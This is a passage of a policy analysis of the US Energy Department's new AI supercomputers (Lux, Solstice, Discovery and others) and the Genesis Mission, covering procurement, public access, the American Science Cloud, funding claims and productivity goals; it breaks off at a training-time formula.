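In an ordinary purchase, a laboratory publishes its technical requirements and asks vendors to bid. It scores the bids, negotiates a contract with the winner and pays in stages as the vendor delivers the machine and shows that it works. Congress provides the money, usually over several years. The government gets the machine, and the laboratory gives most of the computing time to researchers whose proposals it or DOE has judged worthwhile.

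DOE does not appear to have published how it chose the companies for Lux, Solstice and Equinox, or whether their competitors could make offers. The contractor that runs a laboratory normally has to seek competing bids for a large purchase, but it can buy from a single supplier if it justifies the decision in writing. It can also sign a cooperative research agreement with a company, which federal law does not treat as a purchase.

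Lux may have avoided a separate competition more simply. Oak Ridge had already asked for bids in 2024 on Discovery, the successor to Frontier, and Lockwood describes Lux as Discovery's first phase. If he is right, Oak Ridge may have added Lux to a deal it was already making with AMD and the computer maker HPE. That would have saved a lot of time, but vendors bidding in 2024 would not necessarily have known that they were also competing for a second machine.

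OLCF says AMD is "co-investing" in Lux, but neither side has disclosed its share. News reports often call the whole arrangement a $1 billion deal with AMD. For example, Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, describes Lux as the first of two machines under such a deal. DOE called it "more than $1 billion in public-private investment," which includes federal money and also covers Discovery.

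Lux probably accounts for a small part of that $1 billion. The hardware for xAI's Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip, and at that price Lux would cost around $140 million. Even if AMD paid half, its contribution would be well under a tenth of the total.

Lockwood understands that AMD will contribute by buying computing time from Oak Ridge at a price that covers the laboratory's costs. That would make AMD more like an early customer than an investor. Its commitment would help DOE justify building the machine, but DOE would still have to find most of the money in advance, and it would be left with unsold time if AMD later bought less. DOE has not published terms that would confirm or rule out this arrangement, or said who holds legal title to Lux. OLCF operates Lux and charges DOE's standard rate, which suggests that the government owns it.

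OLCF has been much clearer about how it divides the time. It offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, where one node-hour is the use of one eight-chip server for an hour. That equals about 400 servers running nonstop, or roughly 80 percent of the machine. Maintenance and permanent services probably take up the rest.

The Genesis Mission gets half of the 3.5 million node-hours, or the equivalent of about 1,600 chips running all year. The other half is for paid use. AMD will use some of that half to develop and test its products. It will also offer some to other companies and public bodies and help them get the best performance from its chips.

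Paying customers can start in any month and sign up for between six months and five years. They must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for each six-month period. OLCF's example is 3,200 chips for 18 days, spread over the six months, or about 320 chips continuously. This flexibility is valuable to a company that occasionally needs thousands of chips but cannot keep them in constant use. But each minimum purchase uses a fifth of the paid time available in those six months, so Lux could serve at most five such customers at once, and fewer once AMD takes its share.

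### Discovery, due in 2028

Discovery is to replace Frontier as Oak Ridge's main supercomputer. HPE will build it on its new Cray GX5000 design, according to Channel Post MEA's *HPE to Build Next-generation Supercomputer “Discovery” and AI cluster “Lux”*. AMD says the machine will use a later AMD accelerator, the MI430X. Oak Ridge expects delivery in 2028 and performance "significantly" above Frontier's, but has not said how many chips Discovery will have.

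Unlike Lux, Discovery is meant to do simulation and AI equally well. A fusion team could simulate a reactor's plasma at 64-bit precision, train a fast AI approximation on the output and use the approximation to decide what to simulate next, all on one machine. Most large commercial AI clusters are poorly suited to 64-bit simulation, which helps explain why DOE still commissions its own designs.

DOE announced Lux and Discovery together but applied the phrase "new public-private partnership model" to Lux. Discovery looks closer to an ordinary purchase because Oak Ridge asked for bids and will wait years for new hardware. DOE has not said whether AMD will get any computing time on Discovery.

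### Solstice and Equinox, still on paper at Argonne

The Argonne plan is far larger. NVIDIA (2025) announced on October 28, 2025 that it would work with Oracle to build Solstice, with 100,000 Blackwell accelerators, and Equinox, with 10,000. It expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* said only that delivery would come in 2026 and construction would start immediately. Neither announcement gave a date for Solstice.

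As of June 2026, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as "in the planning stages." Equinox had therefore missed Nvidia's date, and the laboratory does not appear to have announced the machine's opening since. Both machines are planned for the Argonne campus, with Equinox in the existing supercomputer building.

Nvidia advertised a combined 2,200 exaflops for these systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers*. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* notes that the figure almost certainly uses 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. It equals 20 petaflops per chip, Nvidia's best-case 4-bit speed, so it can't be compared with El Capitan's 64-bit figure.

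Solstice would have the computing capacity of roughly 240,000 H100s, more than five times that of El Capitan and somewhat more than Colossus had in March 2025, but only about a sixth of Colossus 2's. Nvidia did not say which version of Blackwell Solstice would use. The choice matters for simulation because Nvidia removed nearly all of the 64-bit speed from the later version, Blackwell Ultra, to make room for more AI arithmetic.

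The biggest open question about Solstice is who will pay for it. At Colossus's price and power use per chip, the hardware would cost about $3.5 billion, more than three times what DOE's main computing research program received in fiscal 2024, and it would draw about 150 megawatts, around five times as much as El Capitan. DOE could hardly buy and run such a machine from its normal budget, so Nvidia, Oracle or some other investor would presumably have to pay for most of it. In his notes on Solstice, Lockwood wrote that it was unclear who was paying, where the machine would go or exactly what research it was for. Argonne has since said where it will go.

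It is also unclear who would own and operate the Argonne machines. Tom's Hardware noted that Oracle mainly sells cloud services, rarely builds custom supercomputers, and normally manages the systems it places in customers' buildings. If Oracle owned Solstice and ran it as part of its cloud, Argonne would in effect be hosting the machine and using it at a large discount. If Argonne operated it, as Oak Ridge operates Lux, its engineers would gain experience with a far larger AI cluster than any laboratory has run.

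Oracle also agreed to give DOE immediate access to existing Nvidia chips while the new machines were being built, but DOE did not announce how many chips. Argonne supports Genesis with Aurora, an older and smaller supercomputer, Polaris, and an inference service that lets researchers send questions to language models and scientific models running on the laboratory's computers. Similar services are spreading. After a supercomputing conference in Chicago in November, Lockwood (2026) wrote in *SC'26 recap* that many computing centers had started serving AI models to their users faster than he expected, though often without a clear direction. Lockwood now works for VAST Data, which sells storage systems for supercomputing and AI.

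Argonne's other three machines, Minerva, Janus and Tara, come through an existing partnership with Nvidia, HPE and the technology supplier WWT, according to UChicago News' *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle*. Minerva and Tara are for making predictions with AI, and Janus is for training people to use AI and supercomputers.

### Mission, Vision and Doudna

DOE is still buying other machines in the usual way. In July, the NNSA (2026) confirmed that HPE will build two supercomputers at Los Alamos with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. One, Mission, will replace Crossroads, which is used for nuclear weapons calculations. The other, Vision, will serve unclassified research in fields such as materials and energy. The laboratory expects both to operate in 2027. Darth Sahara (2026) reported on the Russian technology site iXBT in July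 that Los Alamos had begun testing Nvidia's chips in preparation.

Los Alamos called Nvidia and HPE partners in its announcement, but said the project depended on money from Congress. The NNSA would probably want full control of Mission, since outside customers could not share a machine that runs classified weapons codes.

Dell is building a supercomputer called Doudna for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, also with Vera Rubin chips. DOE announced it in May 2025 and named it after Jennifer Doudna, the Berkeley biochemist who shared a Nobel Prize for work on gene editing. The laboratory's computing center serves more than 10,000 researchers, most of whom do unclassified work and pay nothing for computing time.

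| Machine | Laboratory | Companies | Arrangement | Promised date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE; Oracle at first | Partnership | Early 2026 | Open since November 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | Partnership | First half of 2026 (Nvidia); 2026 (DOE) | In planning in June; no opening announced |
| Solstice | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | Partnership | None | In planning in June |
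| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE | Bids, then a joint announcement with Lux | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley | Dell, Nvidia | Ordinary purchase | Late 2026 | Opening not confirmed |
| Mission | Los Alamos | HPE, Nvidia | Ordinary purchase | 2027 | Chips in testing in July |
| Vision | Los Alamos | HPE, Nvidia | Ordinary purchase | 2027 | Chips in testing in July |

The partnerships have a poor record of meeting their dates so far, but ordinary purchases can run much later. Argonne first planned Aurora for 2018. Intel then canceled the chip Aurora was meant to use, and the redesigned machine did not open to researchers until January 2025.

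### Competition, lock-in and public access

DOE argues that the partnerships let the two sides share the investment and the computing power and get machines running sooner, according to ALCF's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. Lux gives this some support, because although it is modest and opened late, researchers have it about two years before they can expect Discovery.

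Moving quickly reduced competition somewhat. When a laboratory publishes its requirements and compares bids, other vendors can challenge the result, and auditors can check whether the government got a fair price. Outsiders cannot check whether the price was fair for Lux or Solstice without knowing who else could have made an offer or what each side pays. The model also favors suppliers rich enough to help finance their own sales. A smaller chip company with a better product for science might win an ordinary competition but be unable to put hundreds of millions of dollars into a machine.

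DOE has avoided relying on a single supplier of accelerators for the new machines. AMD provides them at Oak Ridge, and Nvidia provides them at Argonne, Los Alamos and Berkeley. Intel, which made the accelerators in Aurora, supplies none for the new machines.

Lock-in happens when a customer stays with a supplier because switching has become too expensive. Scientific programs often contain years of tuning for one company's chips, and adapting them to another's can take months. Oak Ridge users face less of this work for now because Frontier, Lux and Discovery all use AMD chips. But with each new AMD machine, they accumulate more code that would need changes if the laboratory later chose Nvidia. Aurora's users, by contrast, may need to do considerable work to make code written for its Intel chips run well on Solstice.

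Ordinary purchases also create lock-in, but the partnerships could make it worse, because a supplier that has paid for part of a machine and uses it every day has more influence over the laboratory than one that only delivered it. Oak Ridge has limited the risk by scheduling work on Lux with Slurm and Kubernetes, two widely used programs that also run on other companies' hardware.

Public access is the more serious concern. On Frontier, a university researcher with a good proposal can get free computing time in almost any field, provided the team publishes its results. Lux has no equivalent share for general research. A scientist whose project is outside Genesis would have to buy at least 1.4 million chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, a plausible commercial price, that would cost $4.2 million, more than most academic research grants. AMD also helps decide which partners get some of the paid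 time, although a federal laboratory runs the machine.

DOE could argue that half of Lux is better than none, and that the half companies pay for may cover costs that would otherwise come out of the research budget. That defense is reasonable if AMD's money made the machine possible, but nobody outside the deal can tell whether it did without knowing how much AMD paid. The question would matter much more at Argonne. If Solstice went ahead with the same division of time as Lux, companies would control the equivalent of 50,000 accelerators on a federal campus, about 12 times Lux's total.

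## The Genesis Mission: its order, platform, money and first results

President Trump created the Genesis Mission, which gets half of Lux's computing time, on November 24, 2025 with Executive Order 14363. The order directs DOE to join its laboratories' computers, data and instruments into one system, the American Science and Security Platform, and to use it to speed up research with AI. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order's full text in the Federal Register, compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition but provides no funding, so DOE had to start Genesis with money Congress had already given it.

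The energy secretary is responsible for the mission inside DOE, and Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, directs it. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, coordinates the other agencies. His role grew in July 2026, when the White House announced in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) that more than 15 agencies would contribute to the mission.

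### The order's deadlines

The order gave DOE and Kratsios a series of deadlines. The dates below count from the day Trump signed it.

| Deadline | Required step | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 (60 days) | DOE sends Kratsios at least 20 scientific challenges | DOE published 26 on February 12 |
| 30 days after DOE's list | Kratsios works with other agencies on a longer list | White House announced challenges for many agencies on July 22 |
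| February 22 (90 days) | DOE identifies available computing, storage and networks | No public inventory known |
| March 24 (120 days) | DOE identifies the first data and models, and plans how to add more | No public plan known |
| July 22 (240 days) | DOE reviews robotic laboratories and production facilities | No public review known |
| August 21 (270 days) | DOE seeks to demonstrate an "initial operating capability" | DOE demonstrated the platform on July 22 |
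| November 24 (one year) | DOE reports to the president on progress | No public report known |

The blank entries are weak evidence of missed deadlines, because the order required DOE to do the work but not to publish anything. Even the challenge list, which Zhang (2026) reported was published on February 12, may have been on time, because DOE could have sent it to Kratsios weeks earlier. The longer list seems more likely to have been late, since it was due in February or March and the White House announced its version in July.

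The 270-day deadline mattered most because it was the only one that called for a working system. The order required DOE only to "seek to" reach "initial operating capability" for at least one challenge, if money allowed. That term comes from military procurement and means that some of the intended users can start using a new system.

DOE demonstrated the platform at the first Genesis Mission Summit, held in Washington 30 days before the deadline. According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Summit Agenda* (2026), Gil's keynote included four three-minute talks by researchers on recent progress in mathematics, imaging, the power grid and national security. In its announcements that day, DOE did not say that the platform had reached its initial operating capability. In August, DOE still wrote on its website that the mission "will build" the platform. But researchers at Oak Ridge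 described using it for plant experiments in September, so DOE probably met the order's undemanding requirement at around the deadline.

### The platform, part by part

The order lists six things the platform should provide, covering computing, data, models and agents, and laboratory equipment. Several teams are building the platform. The American Science Cloud connects its parts and gives users access, while the Transformational AI Models Consortium develops models and tools for making them. The NNSA pays for its own teams and is handling the security challenges separately from the civilian ones.

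The computing comes from Department of Energy (DOE) supercomputers and commercial clouds. In its slides on the mission, DOE lists 17 initial infrastructure partners, including the large computing centers at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Berkeley, and ESnet, the network that carries data between laboratories. Other partners have much narrower roles. The company General Atomics, for instance, contributes a digital twin of its DIII-D fusion machine, meaning a simulation that engineers keep in step with the real equipment.

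Data may be the platform's most distinctive part. The order describes federal scientific datasets as the world's largest such collection and calls for the platform to offer them alongside companies' data and simulation output. Much of this data is hard to use for training. An X-ray image of a battery electrode, for example, is of little use if nobody recorded what the sample was or how the instrument was set. The American Science Cloud's *Webinar Q&A* defines "AI-ready" data as clean, validated and machine-readable, with enough description to train a model, but does not require a single format. DOE has a team of "data detectives" whose job is to find out what data the laboratories have and where they keep it.

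The order calls for "domain-specific foundation models," each covering a scientific field, and for AI agents, systems that use a model to carry out a task in several steps. An agent might read papers on an alloy, choose a simulation, run it on a supercomputer and use the result to plan the next one. The models consortium builds parts that many projects can share, such as software for preparing data, testing models and coordinating agents. It also has a team for safety and security.

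The last group, instruments and robotic laboratories, is meant to let AI models direct experiments and learn from the results. A model proposes an experiment, robots carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the model uses the measurements to choose the next one. This group is probably the hardest to standardize. Supercomputers run broadly similar software, but a neutron source and a plant-growing laboratory have little in common. A mistake by an agent could also ruin samples or damage equipment.

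The American Science Cloud's developers want to put all of this behind one programming interface. A programmer could then request a dataset at one laboratory and computing time at another without learning each laboratory's system. The project's presentation slides list ten companies on its industry council, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

*Designing FAIR Workflows at OLCF* (2025), a paper on making scientific data and software easier to find and reuse, predicts that the American service will have much in common with the European Open Science Cloud. The European Commission started work on that project in 2015. DOE can learn from it, but its age suggests that connecting many institutions' data takes much longer than the 270 days in Trump's order.

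### How a research team uses the American Science Cloud

Suppose a university chemist has won one of the small "Phase I" Genesis grants and wants an AI agent to search the literature on battery materials. As project leader, the chemist first fills in a questionnaire about the computing the team will need. If the American Science Cloud's staff approve an exploratory project, they send instructions for joining. Each team member then applies for an account through a web portal, myAmSC, and the chemist approves who may join the project.

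The team members can sign in with their university accounts. The American Science Cloud's *Federated ID / SSO* describes how the university confirms a person's identity and the cloud links that identity to its own account. A laboratory that wants to add a computer or service to the cloud must adopt the same login system, which may take some work because each laboratory has its own security rules.

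The chemist can now reach AI models through the Model Access Gateway, a single entry point to several kinds of software. These include large language models and embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a program can find passages with similar meanings. The gateway also provides servers that let a language model use outside tools and data. According to the American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)*, users get a chat page and a basic tool for building agents. All use of the chat page counts against the project's allowance.

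To go further, the team might look up a battery dataset in the cloud's catalog, adapt a model to it and run the adapted model on a supercomputer. Users can reach only the resources a computing center has allocated to them, so joining the cloud does not by itself give the chemist time on Frontier.

| Service | What it does | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Single sign-on | Lets people use their home institution's login | Open to early users and gateway users |
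| Model Access Gateway | Gives access to companies' and other models | Open to approved Phase I teams |
| myAmSC portal | Manages accounts and projects | Early users only; reduced version for gateway users due July 13, 2026 |
| Data catalog | Lists datasets, their locations and how to get them | In the product catalog |
| Model services | Store and adapt models, and track experiments | In the product catalog |
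| Curated software | Lets the same AI program run at different laboratories | In the product catalog |
| One interface for the whole platform | Connects data, models, computing and instruments | Stated goal |

The American Science Cloud is currently open only to Phase I teams with gateway approval, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, so most scientists cannot use it. Its developers had planned to deploy first versions in early January 2026 as trials for early users. They seem to have prioritized chat and logins over the harder work of linking instruments and supercomputers, which makes sense if they want hundreds of new teams to start quickly. But those teams could get chat from a commercial service, so the cloud will be most useful once its other parts work together.

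### Specialized models, with frontier models from companies

Genesis pays for specialized scientific models and for projects that apply AI to particular research problems. It is not training a general model to compete with those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The order refers to "domain-specific foundation models," and the early projects DOE has chosen include a foundation model for magnetic fusion, another for images from X-ray and neutron sources, and a set of agents for the power grid.

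When researchers need a general model, they use one from a company. The American Science Cloud's *MAG* advertises the gateway as a way to reach "frontier AI models," and DOE has said that its grant winners will get advanced models and software from industry partners. Glenn Lockwood recommended a similar approach in his response to FASST. But it makes DOE depend on companies for the general reasoning that many of its agents need. A company could raise its prices. It could also withdraw a model or change the model's behavior in the middle of a study, which would make results harder to reproduce.

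The July 2025 law that funded the American Science Cloud also directed DOE to begin small efforts on "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering. The term could mean an ordinary model that developers retrain on the experiments it proposes, or something more ambitious, closer to an AI system that improves its own design. The models consortium has a team on self-improvement, but DOE has published little about the team's work.

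The other term is "Super Intelligence," which DOE began using in place of "AI" in October 2026 announcements. The kinds of projects did not change. One, for example, will design rugged microchips, and another will help run particle accelerators. The projects may use very capable models, but the new name is not evidence that DOE has built one.

### Government money

News reports have linked several large dollar figures to Genesis, but it would be a mistake to add them together because some are grants from DOE's budget, some are other agencies' plans, and some are the companies' own valuations of services they may provide.

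| Announced | Amount | Source of the money | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $320 million | DOE | AI projects, mostly at national laboratories |
| July 2026 | More than $250 million | DOE | 278 research projects |
| October 2026 | $159 million | DOE | 12 larger projects |
| June 2026 | $1 billion | DOE and Japan | Joint research partnership |
| July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Federal agencies | Commitments to the wider mission |
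| July 2026 | More than $800 million | Consortium members | Mostly unspecified mix of services and money |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 11 partners | AI tools and computing credits |

DOE's first big funding round, in December 2025, paid for much of the platform. Some of that money came from the July 2025 law, which gave DOE $150 million for the American Science Cloud and for scientific AI models. According to *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (2026), a plan by astronomers who hope to use the platform, DOE divided its funding for the cloud among infrastructure, the models consortium, trial projects on preparing data, and starting grants for teams building models in particular fields.

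In March 2026, DOE invited applications for another $293 million. Phase I projects would get $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months to test whether AI gives researchers a real advantage on one problem. Phase II projects would get $6 million to $15 million over three years to develop approaches that have already passed such a test. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that Phase II applicants had to have a private-sector partner.

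The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists the leaders of the 278 projects chosen in July. Universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. Companies lead few projects even though they are the largest group of participants, with 157 of the 342 institutions. So the July round reached well beyond the laboratories, which had received most of the December money.

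Most of the July grants were small. The largest, a three-year nuclear energy project, will get $60 million, four times the upper limit for a Phase II award in DOE's slides. Gil put the total from DOE's budget at more than $250 million, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). That leaves an average of roughly $700,000 for each of the other projects, within the Phase I range. DOE also warned that selection did not commit it to provide funding, because it still had to negotiate the terms of each grant.

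In October, DOE added 12 Phase II projects, averaging about $13 million each, and six Phase I projects. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects, one more than the July and October counts combined. If the July and October funding amounts do not overlap, DOE has promised more than $400 million from a call that offered $293 million.

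The figure of more than $5 billion is much less certain. It covers many agencies, and the White House describes their contributions as research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. It is unclear how much of the total is new money, how much the agencies would have spent on similar work anyway, and whether it includes DOE's grants. Two agencies gave numbers at the summit. The Defense Department expected to commit more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, and NASA's administrator estimated that his agency would contribute more than $100 million over the next few years.

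Congress had not yet passed the fiscal 2027 spending bills when the Defense Department made that pledge, so most of its contribution was still a plan. The department's best-documented project is DB-FORGE, a biosecurity computing system it is developing with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Funding for DB-FORGE would grow from $30 million in fiscal 2026 to $150 million in fiscal 2027, according to Skinner, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI.

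### The consortium and the companies' credits

DOE had started recruiting companies before it had grants to offer. In December 2025 it signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations, including most of the leading American AI developers and chip companies. They had either responded to a DOE request or already had related projects with the laboratories, according to *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*. Such memorandums usually state an intention to cooperate and leave the binding terms for later contracts. Anthropic is the only one of the 24 missing from a longer list of partners on DOE's website, though it was among the companies that pledged support in October. DOE has not explained the omission.

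On February 9, 2026, DOE launched the Genesis Mission Consortium, which gives companies and laboratories a single place to find partners and sign agreements. It also runs working groups on models, data, computing and robotics. TechWerx, an intermediary that the nonprofit RTI International operates for DOE, manages the consortium. By July the consortium had all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. DOE then opened it to universities, which by then were leading most of the new research projects.

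Consortium members had promised more than $800 million by the July summit. The Department of Energy (2026) counted computing credits, access to models, cloud services, scientists' expertise, research partnerships and direct funding toward that figure, but did not give an amount for each. Google's share was $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units companies use to charge for their models. IBM offered up to $50 million of access to quantum computers over five years, according to GovCon Wire.

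In October the White House announced $2.4 billion from 11 partners. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, together about 70 percent of the total. It is unclear whether the $2.4 billion includes the $800 million from July, AMD's investment in Lux, or any Nvidia contribution to the planned machines at Argonne.

Credits are worth less to a laboratory than the same amount in cash. A company normally values them at the price it charges customers, which is higher than the cost of providing the service. A research team can spend them only on that company's products, not on paying a graduate student or repairing a microscope. They can still be very useful to a team that would otherwise have to buy the same service. They also let scientists try expensive models before spending their own budget, which may bring the company long-term customers. The credits could also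 create conflicts of interest when laboratories test the donors' models.

### First results

Most of the published information about Genesis covers plans, awards and partners. The best-documented use of the platform so far is a plant experiment at Oak Ridge. In *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL*, Rosendo, Souza and colleagues (2026) connected the Advanced Plant Phenotyping Laboratory to the Frontier supercomputer. Phenotyping means measuring a plant's physical traits, such as growth and leaf area, so that researchers can relate them to its genes and environment. The experiment is part of OPAL, a larger project to link laboratories that run many of their own experiments.

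The team used five services from the platform. One kept long-running programs going, one sent the right version of each AI model to the computer that needed it, one gave the team controlled access to language models, and one stored experimental data where the different programs could reach it. The fifth recorded how each result was produced, which is important in automated research because a scientist who doubts a result needs to know which data, model and settings were used.

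This shows that the platform can support a real experiment across two facilities, and the platform spares a project from building all five services itself. The result is much weaker evidence that the platform speeds up discovery. To show that, researchers would have to run comparable experiments with and without the platform and compare the time, cost and quality of the results. Rosendo and colleagues also had advantages that most users lack, because they all work at Oak Ridge, which has both facilities and helps build the platform. A university team may find the same work considerably harder.

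When DOE announced the October projects, Gil said the Phase II teams had "already demonstrated what is possible" with AI, but the published descriptions mostly cover planned work. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin of SPARC, its fusion demonstration machine, to simulate and improve how it runs. A team led by the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold and use it to train models for engineering crops and microbes. Both goals are specific enough for outsiders to check later.

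The Phase I projects should provide better evidence, because DOE asked each team for a quantitative test of "AI advantage." A materials team could, for instance, make 50 samples chosen by a model and 50 chosen by experienced chemists, then compare how many in each group have the desired properties. With nearly 300 projects, DOE would learn a good deal about where AI helps even if only a modest share succeeded.

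DOE's schedule may weaken those tests. It planned to decide after six months whether a project could advance, but the deadline for Phase I teams to apply for the larger grants is December 17, 2026. That is less than five months after the July announcement, and teams could start only after negotiating their grants. DOE said the date might change. If it doesn't, many teams will have to apply for $6 million or more before they know whether their approach works.

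### The goal of doubling scientific productivity

DOE aims to double the "productivity and impact" of American science and engineering within a decade. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reported the goal as a DOE forecast. The executive order does not include this target, only the looser aim of multiplying the return on public research spending. The White House has instead described the goal as doubling the country's research and development "output."

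These goals are different. Productivity is output divided by inputs such as money or researchers' time. If Congress doubled research budgets and scientists worked as before, output might double while productivity stayed the same. Doubling productivity in ten years would require growth of about 7 percent a year across fields as different as particle physics and crop science.

Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reported a bolder prediction from Gil, that research would go a hundred times faster. That may well be possible for a single step, such as a simulation that a fast AI model can replace, but the whole project would speed up much less. If simulation takes 10 percent of a project's time and AI makes it 100 times faster, the project finishes only about 10 percent sooner. To double the project's speed, AI would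 have to save half of the total time, which includes building equipment, growing samples and waiting to use an instrument. This is a good reason for DOE to put robotic laboratories on the platform as well as computers.

DOE aims to use AI to help people make decisions about the power grid 20 to 100 times faster, but expects this to improve the cost and reliability of electricity by up to 10 percent. Faster decisions are valuable only if they lead to a better grid, and crews still have to build the power lines.

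DOE does not appear to have published a baseline or a formula for measuring national scientific productivity. The order's annual report must cover publications, prototypes, "measurable scientific advances," and the number of users and partnerships. Publications are easy to count but make a poor target, especially now that AI can write papers quickly. A better measure might compare the cost and time of reaching a result that scientists agree is useful, such as a battery material that meets a given standard. DOE would still have to separate the effect of Genesis from that of AI tools scientists would have used anyway.

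In July the White House told research agencies to study which of their programs have the greatest impact. Those studies might eventually provide better measures. But without a baseline from 2025 or 2026, DOE could declare success in 2035 by citing almost any figures that had doubled.

The strategy also depends on institutions that DOE does not control. *The Genesis Mission*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, warns that the American research system is hard to coordinate and that earlier attempts have struggled or failed. CSIS fears that Genesis could leave most research outside the national laboratories unchanged. The large number of university projects partly addresses that concern, but most run for nine months, and a short grant gives a university little reason to reorganize how it shares data or runs its laboratories.

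### Does Genesis take money from other research?

Scientists' most serious complaint about the mission is that DOE is paying for it by cutting other research. Almeida (2026), on the blog of a company that sells grant-writing software, reported that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March that DOE would cut their program budgets for fiscal 2026 by about a third. Congress had rejected the administration's plan to cut DOE's Office of Science by 7 percent and kept its funding fairly steady. Almeida attributed the cuts to DOE moving money from traditional research grants to Genesis.

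In November 2026, Gil "pushed back on reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis" (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

Findings from the Institute for Progress lend some support to the critics' account of where the money comes from. It found that most of the funding for the December awards and the $293 million call came from DOE's regular annual appropriations or from money the laboratories set aside for research of their own choosing, and only some came from the July 2025 law. When the Office of Science's annual budget of about $8 billion stays flat, any new spending on Genesis has to replace other spending.

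That does not show that Genesis caused the cuts in nuclear physics. IFP also found that much of the money went to efforts the Office of Science was already funding. If DOE just renamed an existing AI project and kept its budget the same, no other scientist lost anything. The critics are right if DOE ended physics grants to pay for new AI projects. Both could have happened in different programs. The evidence for a cut of a third is weak because it comes from a blog post by a company that benefits when grant applicants are worried. DOE could make the dispute easier to settle by publishing what each program spent on Genesis and what it had spent on the same kinds of work the year before.

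The Department of Energy (DOE) has continued to offer ordinary research grants. In September 2026, it opened its annual call to fields including nuclear physics and fusion (*Energy Department Announces Up to $400 Million for Basic Research*, 2026). The call shows that DOE has not abandoned basic research, but $400 million is the maximum, and the announcement does not show which fields lost money elsewhere.

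The administration's budget requests make Gil's position harder to defend. For fiscal 2027 it asked Congress to cut the Office of Science by 15 percent (about $1.2 billion) while expanding Genesis. The House Appropriations Committee instead proposed a 1 percent increase, according to AIP's *The Week of May 25, 2026* (2026). Liu (2026) pointed out in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that budget cuts at the agencies leading the AI effort could undermine it too. Genesis depends on new measurements to train its models and on working scientists to check the models' predictions, and other research programs pay for much of both.

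## Can the laboratories build and run frontier AI clusters?

Genesis gets its general-purpose models from companies, but DOE also promotes the mission by pointing to its own computers. In slides from May 2026, DOE advertised supercomputers "totaling >4 ZettaFLOPs" that use only about 230 megawatts. Most of the four zettaflops must come from unfinished machines. Besides computing power, training a frontier model takes software that keeps many thousands of chips working together and engineers who can fix problems at any hour for weeks.

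### What the four zettaflops include

DOE did not list the machines it counted, and it described the precision only as "low" in a footnote. The computers running in late 2026 cannot account for the total. In their fastest low-precision formats, El Capitan has a theoretical peak of about 87 exaflops, Lux 40 and Frontier 14.4. Aurora adds 25 to 100, depending on the precision and on whether one uses Intel's advertised speed or the speed its chips achieve in practice. Together the four machines reach about 0.2 zettaflops, a twentieth of DOE's figure. Chipmakers sometimes quote speeds twice as high for calculations in which half of the numbers are zero, but even on that basis the total would be less than a tenth of DOE's figure.

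The power figure also suggests that the machines are unfinished. Four zettaflops from 230 megawatts is about 17 exaflops per megawatt, compared with about 3 for El Capitan.

Solstice, the planned 100,000-chip machine at Argonne, probably accounts for most of the difference. Nvidia originally said that Solstice and the smaller Equinox would use Blackwell chips and reach a combined 2.2 zettaflops. In May 2026 gentic.news, an AI news site, reported that Solstice would instead use the newer Vera Rubin chips and reach 5 zettaflops, which would cover DOE's total by itself.

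The power figures do not quite fit this explanation. Nvidia's Dion Harris said Solstice, the second phase at Argonne, would draw 200 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware, and El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora already draw 93 megawatts together. DOE must have left out some machines or assumed that Solstice would use less power. Genesis director Darío Gil gave Power Magazine a target of 2027 for the 100,000-chip cluster.

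Even with every planned machine, DOE would have little computing compared with one large private customer. OpenAI's lease at Portsmouth covers 8 gigawatts of IT capacity, about 35 times the power of DOE's advertised fleet, and the first phase would use more than three times the fleet's power. At DOE's ratio of computing to power, the full campus would reach about 140 zettaflops. Portsmouth is also unfinished, but DOE's three working exascale computers together draw less than a tenth of the power of the largest operating private campus.

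### How long a frontier training run would take

A simple formula gives a rough training time:

time = training operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization)

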